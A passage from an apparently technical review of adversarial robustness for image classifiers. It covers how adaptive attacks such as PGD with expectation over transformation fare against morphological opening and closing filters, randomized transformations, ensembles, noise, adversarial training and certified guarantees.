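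Visibility is harder to judge. Sharma and colleagues doubted the L∞ norm as a measure of distortion because their low-frequency perturbations were visible. In a small study by Shaar and colleagues, eight people judged whether single pictures were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean pictures to be original, but only 19.0% of those from the smooth attack. The figures for two attacks that changed pixels directly were 19.2% and 11.5%, so the smooth perturbations were about as easy to notice as the fine ones. *IDATA* (2026) reports that confining an attack to the low-frequency part of a diffusion model's internal representation gave a better balance between transfer and visibility than changing the whole representation.

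A visible change may also go unrecognized as an attack. Dabouei and colleagues point out that smooth perturbations can pass for natural effects such as shadows, and many classifiers process images that no person inspects. The missing measurement for opening and closing is the perturbation budget that a coarse attack needs. A researcher could run PGD while applying the same change to every pixel in a block, for blocks of 3, 8 and 16 pixels, and record the smallest budget that fools the filtered classifier on half of the images.

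## Whether randomness, ensembles or robust training rescue the filter

An opening or a closing alone probably gives little protection against an attacker who knows about it. A defender can combine it with random choices, other filters, noise or adversarial training. Tests of related filters suggest that random choices and voting add little once the attacker adapts. Noise and adversarial training add robustness, but they also work without a filter, so it is hard to tell how much a filter contributes. Meng and colleagues' tests of their ATHENA ensembles seem to be the only published adaptive attacks on such a combination that includes an opening or a closing.

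### Choosing the structuring element at random

If the system draws a new structuring element at random for each image, the attacker can't know which pixels the filter will copy. Some attacks depend on knowing the element. For example, two black pixels three columns apart make a 3×3 open-close filter break a white stroke three pixels high, but a 2×2 open-close filter restores the whole stroke.

The standard response is expectation over transformation, EOT. The attacker raises the average loss over the filter's random draws instead of the loss for one draw. If θ is the element drawn, the attack becomes:

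maximise the average over θ of L(f(g_θ(x + δ)), y), over all δ in S

Each PGD step then works as follows:

1. Draw m structuring elements in the same way as the defender.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss through each of the m filters.
3. Average the gradients and move each pixel in the direction of the average's sign.

The attacker may not need to sample structuring elements. If the defender chooses randomly among ten, the attacker can compute the gradient for each and weight it by the probability that the defender chooses that element. This gives the exact average gradient, with ten times the computation per step.

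The attacker can also look for patterns that survive every filter the defence might pick. A pattern of 5×5 blocks on a flat background, for example, passes unchanged through openings and closings with 2×2, 3×3 and 5×5 squares, so choosing randomly among those sizes gives no protection against it.

Random resizing and padding, an earlier defence, relied on the same uncertainty. Its designers tested an attack on a few fixed resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues then used EOT to bypass the defence. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that random transformations also stopped making networks that label every pixel more robust once the attacker averaged the gradients.

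Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that averaging gradients over several random draws is often unnecessary. They attacked a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Fifty PGD steps with one draw each and ten steps with five draws each both had a success rate of 100%. They also repeated earlier attacks on five published random defences, this time without averaging, and had success rates of 96% to 100%. The attack on random resizing needed only 200 gradients instead of 30,000. PGD uses a new draw at every step, so many small steps average over the draws anyway.

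EOT did help against very strong noise. When the defence added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, a targeted attack using 1,000 gradients succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one. Choosing randomly among a few small structuring elements probably introduces much less randomness than such noise.

### Robustness that comes from extra errors

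Strong randomness makes the classifier less accurate on clean images, so defenders usually retrain it on randomly transformed images. Gao and colleagues prove in a simple setting that the defence protects less as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the randomness.

In their example, the input is a single number. The two classes are centred on +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 before classification. The table applies their formulas to a budget of 0.5 and a random number with a standard deviation of 1.

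| Stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retraining and a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The defence never raises accuracy under attack, but Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where it helps at first and then stops helping. The random shift causes so many errors on clean inputs that the attacker has fewer correct answers to overturn.

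The same trade-off appeared on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with up to six random transformations. Retraining the network raised clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks at 8/255 then succeeded almost every time. A network retrained to give the same answer for every structuring element would probably be easier to attack for the same reason. Randomness can still slow down an attacker who can make only a few queries.

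The six transformations came from a larger defence called BaRT. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes how BaRT randomly chooses which transformations to apply, in what order and with what settings, from groups that include JPEG compression, swirling and denoising. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) attacks a version with only differentiable transformations, which had 87.4% accuracy on clean Imagenette images. At a perturbation size of 16/255, accuracy was 65.3% when the attacker used BPDA with small trained networks as substitutes for most transformations, 41.3% with the identity as the substitute, and 26.1% with the exact gradient. An opening also has an exact gradient, so a test of random openings using a poor substitute could greatly overstate their robustness.

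Sitawarin and colleagues tuned their own defence with 33 transformations and attacked it with a better loss function and optimiser. On Imagenette, accuracy was 70.8% under an ordinary EOT attack and 6.3% under the new one. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at 8/255 was 33.8% under the ordinary attack and 29.9% under the new one.

### Several filters that vote or flag disagreement

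Different filters remove different perturbations, so fooling several at once might be harder. Feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels to remove small changes to many pixels, and uses a median filter to remove large changes to a few.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested such combinations against attackers who knew every component. They first attacked single filters, searching for the smallest perturbation that still fooled the classifier after filtering. The attacks succeeded on every image, and the table gives the average L2 norms of the perturbations.

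| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median | 1.29 | Not reported |
| 5×5 median | 0.61 | Not reported |
| Two brightness levels (MNIST) or eight (CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector combining fewer levels and a 2×2 median | 4.76 | 0.601 |

This is the closest published test to an adaptive attack on an opening, since a median is more like an opening than the averaging filter that Xiao and colleagues attacked. The 3×3 median made digits slightly easier to attack, and the 5×5 median more than halved the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, probably because it had already damaged the digits. A 5×5 opening could have the same problem, since it erases thin strokes.

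To get past the detector, He and colleagues combined the gradients for the original and median-filtered images, and kept only adversarial images with low disagreement scores. On CIFAR-10, these adversarial images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean images, so they looked less suspicious than the clean ones.

The CIFAR-10 figures also suggest that the attack on the reduction in brightness levels alone was weak and probably missed smaller perturbations. An image that passes the detector usually has to fool the classifier after that reduction too, yet the attack on the detector succeeded with a smaller perturbation.

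Voting forced attackers to use larger perturbations but did not stop them. He et al. attacked an ensemble of one general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on some of the digits. For every image, they found a perturbation that made all the classifiers capable of giving a chosen wrong label agree on it. The perturbations had an average L2 norm of 2.50, 81% more than for a single network. On CIFAR-10, combining three unrelated detectors raised the norm from 0.11 to 0.18, still an average change of less than one brightness level per value. Perturbations designed for one detector often fooled the others. For example, those that fooled one of the three also fooled the other two 51% and 92% of the time.

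Openings with squares of different sizes are likely to have even more weaknesses in common. The pattern of 5×5 blocks passes unchanged through every opening with a smaller square, so if a single network classifies all the filtered versions, its predictions agree and there is no disagreement to flag.

### Adding noise before the filter

Stalder and colleagues argue that random noise and filters stop different attacks, depending on the shape of the region of adversarial images around a clean image. Their argument takes the volume of this region as fixed. A filter pulls perturbed images towards the clean one, so it fails if a thin filament of the region reaches close to the clean image. Random noise easily moves an image out of a thin filament, but not out of a large ball. A filter can pull the image out of the ball, however, if the ball lies near the edge of the attacker's budget. Noise and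 a filter together should therefore stop more attacks than either alone.

Their argument assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged, shrinks every deviation from them and varies smoothly. They acknowledge that real filters alter clean images. An opening meets none of these conditions, because it changes most photographs, lets a uniform shift through at full strength, and can switch abruptly from copying one pixel to another.

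The CIFAR-10 tests used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 46 brightness levels, followed by ten passes of a bilateral filter. The networks were trained on images processed in the same way. The attacks in the table had a budget of about 8/255.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Attack with 10 gradients, no averaging | EOT attack with 100 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
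| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise, then filter (50 passes at test time) | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |

Under the EOT attack, the filter alone raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point and the noise alone by 11.8. Together they raised it by 18.7, so the filter added about seven points to the gain from noise alone.

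These attacks could differentiate through the filter because the preprocessor was a layer of the network, but they were fairly short. With noise and ten filter passes, accuracy was 36.5% when the attack used ten gradients and 18.9% when it used 100, and more gradients might lower it further.

Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack, TABPDA, on their own preprocessor. They kept the bilateral filter but left out the noise, reasoning that it averages to zero. Strictly, this shortcut is valid only for linear filters, and it would fail badly for an opening. If noise randomly raises or lowers each pixel of a flat wall by 46 levels, a 3×3 opening makes the wall about 45 levels darker on average. An attacker would have to average over noisy images instead.

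The extra gain from combining noise and filtering disappeared on Imagenet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Under the EOT attack at about 4/255, accuracy was 11.5% without preprocessing, 28.1% with the bilateral filter, 36.1% with noise and 37.1% with both. The last two figures are too close to show a difference. The filter alone helped far more than it did on CIFAR-10, which is encouraging for filters on photographs. Tests of an opening with noise should still include noise alone, because the noise may account for most of the gain.

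### Adversarial training with the filter in place

Adversarial training looks for network weights w that keep the loss low even on attacked images. With a filter g in front of the network, the problem becomes:

minimise over w the average over training images of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f_w(g(x + δ)), y) ]

For each batch of training images, an attack such as PGD finds damaging perturbations, and a training step then adjusts the network to classify the attacked images correctly.

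Robust training also works without the filter. To measure what the filter adds, researchers need to train a second network in the same way without it, then run the strongest adaptive attack they can on each system. If robust accuracy is 65% with the filter and 64% without it, the filter has added one percentage point.

Stalder and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their combination of noise and bilateral filtering on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The networks are wide residual networks (WRNs) of different sizes. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

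| Network and training | No preprocessor, AutoAttack | Preprocessor, AutoAttack | Preprocessor, AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4, 400 epochs | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, 3,000 epochs | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The EOT results allow a better comparison with the networks without the preprocessor, because the noise weakens ordinary AutoAttack. Under EOT, the preprocessor added 4.1 to 6.5 points for the smaller networks and 1.6 for the largest. The comparison for the largest network is uneven, because the version without the preprocessor came from earlier work and had three times as much generated training data. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the bilateral filter hides useful gradients from some attacks, which would explain part of the gain at larger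 perturbation budgets. They did not test adversarial training with only the filter or only the noise, so the gain may come mostly from the noise.

Adversarial training through an opening can also leave the network learning from weak perturbations, because training attacks often take only about ten steps and PGD with exact minima can stall on an opening within that time. Sitawarin and colleagues had similar trouble with random transformations, where their attack produced training examples that were too weak. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained defence was still less robust than ordinary adversarial training. Soft minima might produce stronger training examples for an opening.

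*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attempt to combine a filter with adversarial training, entered in a 2017 competition at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Yerkebulan Berdibekov placed a 2×2 median filter in front of several adversarially trained networks and averaged their predictions. His entry came fourth among 107 defences. It classified 91.2% of the attacked images correctly on average, but only 29.2% under the worst attack.

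Berdibekov also tested four adversarially trained networks with and without the filter, at 16/255. The attacks did not account for the filter.

| Networks the attacker used | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 87.5% | 85.6% |
| Seven ordinary networks | 71.3% | 65.0% |
| The four defended networks | 0% | 60.6% |
| Nine networks, including those four | 0.6% | 56.9% |

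The filter helped greatly when the attacker had used the defended networks, and slightly lowered accuracy otherwise. It made little difference for ordinary networks, so Berdibekov doubted that it was removing the perturbations at all. During the competition, other teams developed smoother perturbations that fooled filtered defences up to 50–60% of the time.

### Provable guarantees

Some methods can prove that a classifier f gives the same label to every image within L∞ distance r of a given image. Openings and closings never increase the L∞ distance between two images, so if the proof holds for the images within r of the filtered image g(x), then f(g(x′)) = f(g(x)) for every image x′ within r of the original x.

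The filter preserves this guarantee but does not widen it. Suppose f changes its label when g(x) brightens uniformly by slightly more than r. Since g(x + c) = g(x) + c, brightening x by the same amount also changes the label. In other cases the system may be more robust than the proof shows, because the attacker can only feed f images that the filter can output, and the nearest image with a different label may not be one of them.

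A guarantee that the label stays constant does not ensure that the label is correct. If an opening erases a thin 7 and the classifier labels the resulting black image as a 1, the guarantee holds even though the label is wrong.

If a proof covers only the network behind a 3×3 opening, the L2 radius it guarantees around the original image is a fifth of the radius around the opened image. Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, avoids this loss if the noise is added before the opening, because it can certify any classifier, including the opening and network combined. The radius then depends on how consistently the combined system labels the noisy copies. The network would need training on noisy images that have been opened, because the opening darkens them.

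### Opening and closing a decision region

In the theory of adversarial training, opening and closing are applied to a classifier's decision regions, not to individual pictures. Each point is a whole image, and a two-class classifier is represented by the set A of images it assigns to class 1. Dilating A by ε adds every image within ε of it, and eroding A removes every image within ε of its boundary. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, prove that neither opening nor closing A increases the classifier's expected error under attacks with budget ε. This error depends only on the dilation and erosion of A. Opening A leaves its erosion unchanged and can only shrink its dilation, which cannot add errors, and a similar argument works for closing. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and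 geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, use this geometric approach to compare the most robust classifier with the most accurate one. Under certain conditions on the data, the distance between their decision boundaries is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth enough. Neither result supports filtering pictures with a 3×3 square, because the structuring element in this theory is a ball in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and applying it smooths the decision boundary without changing any picture.
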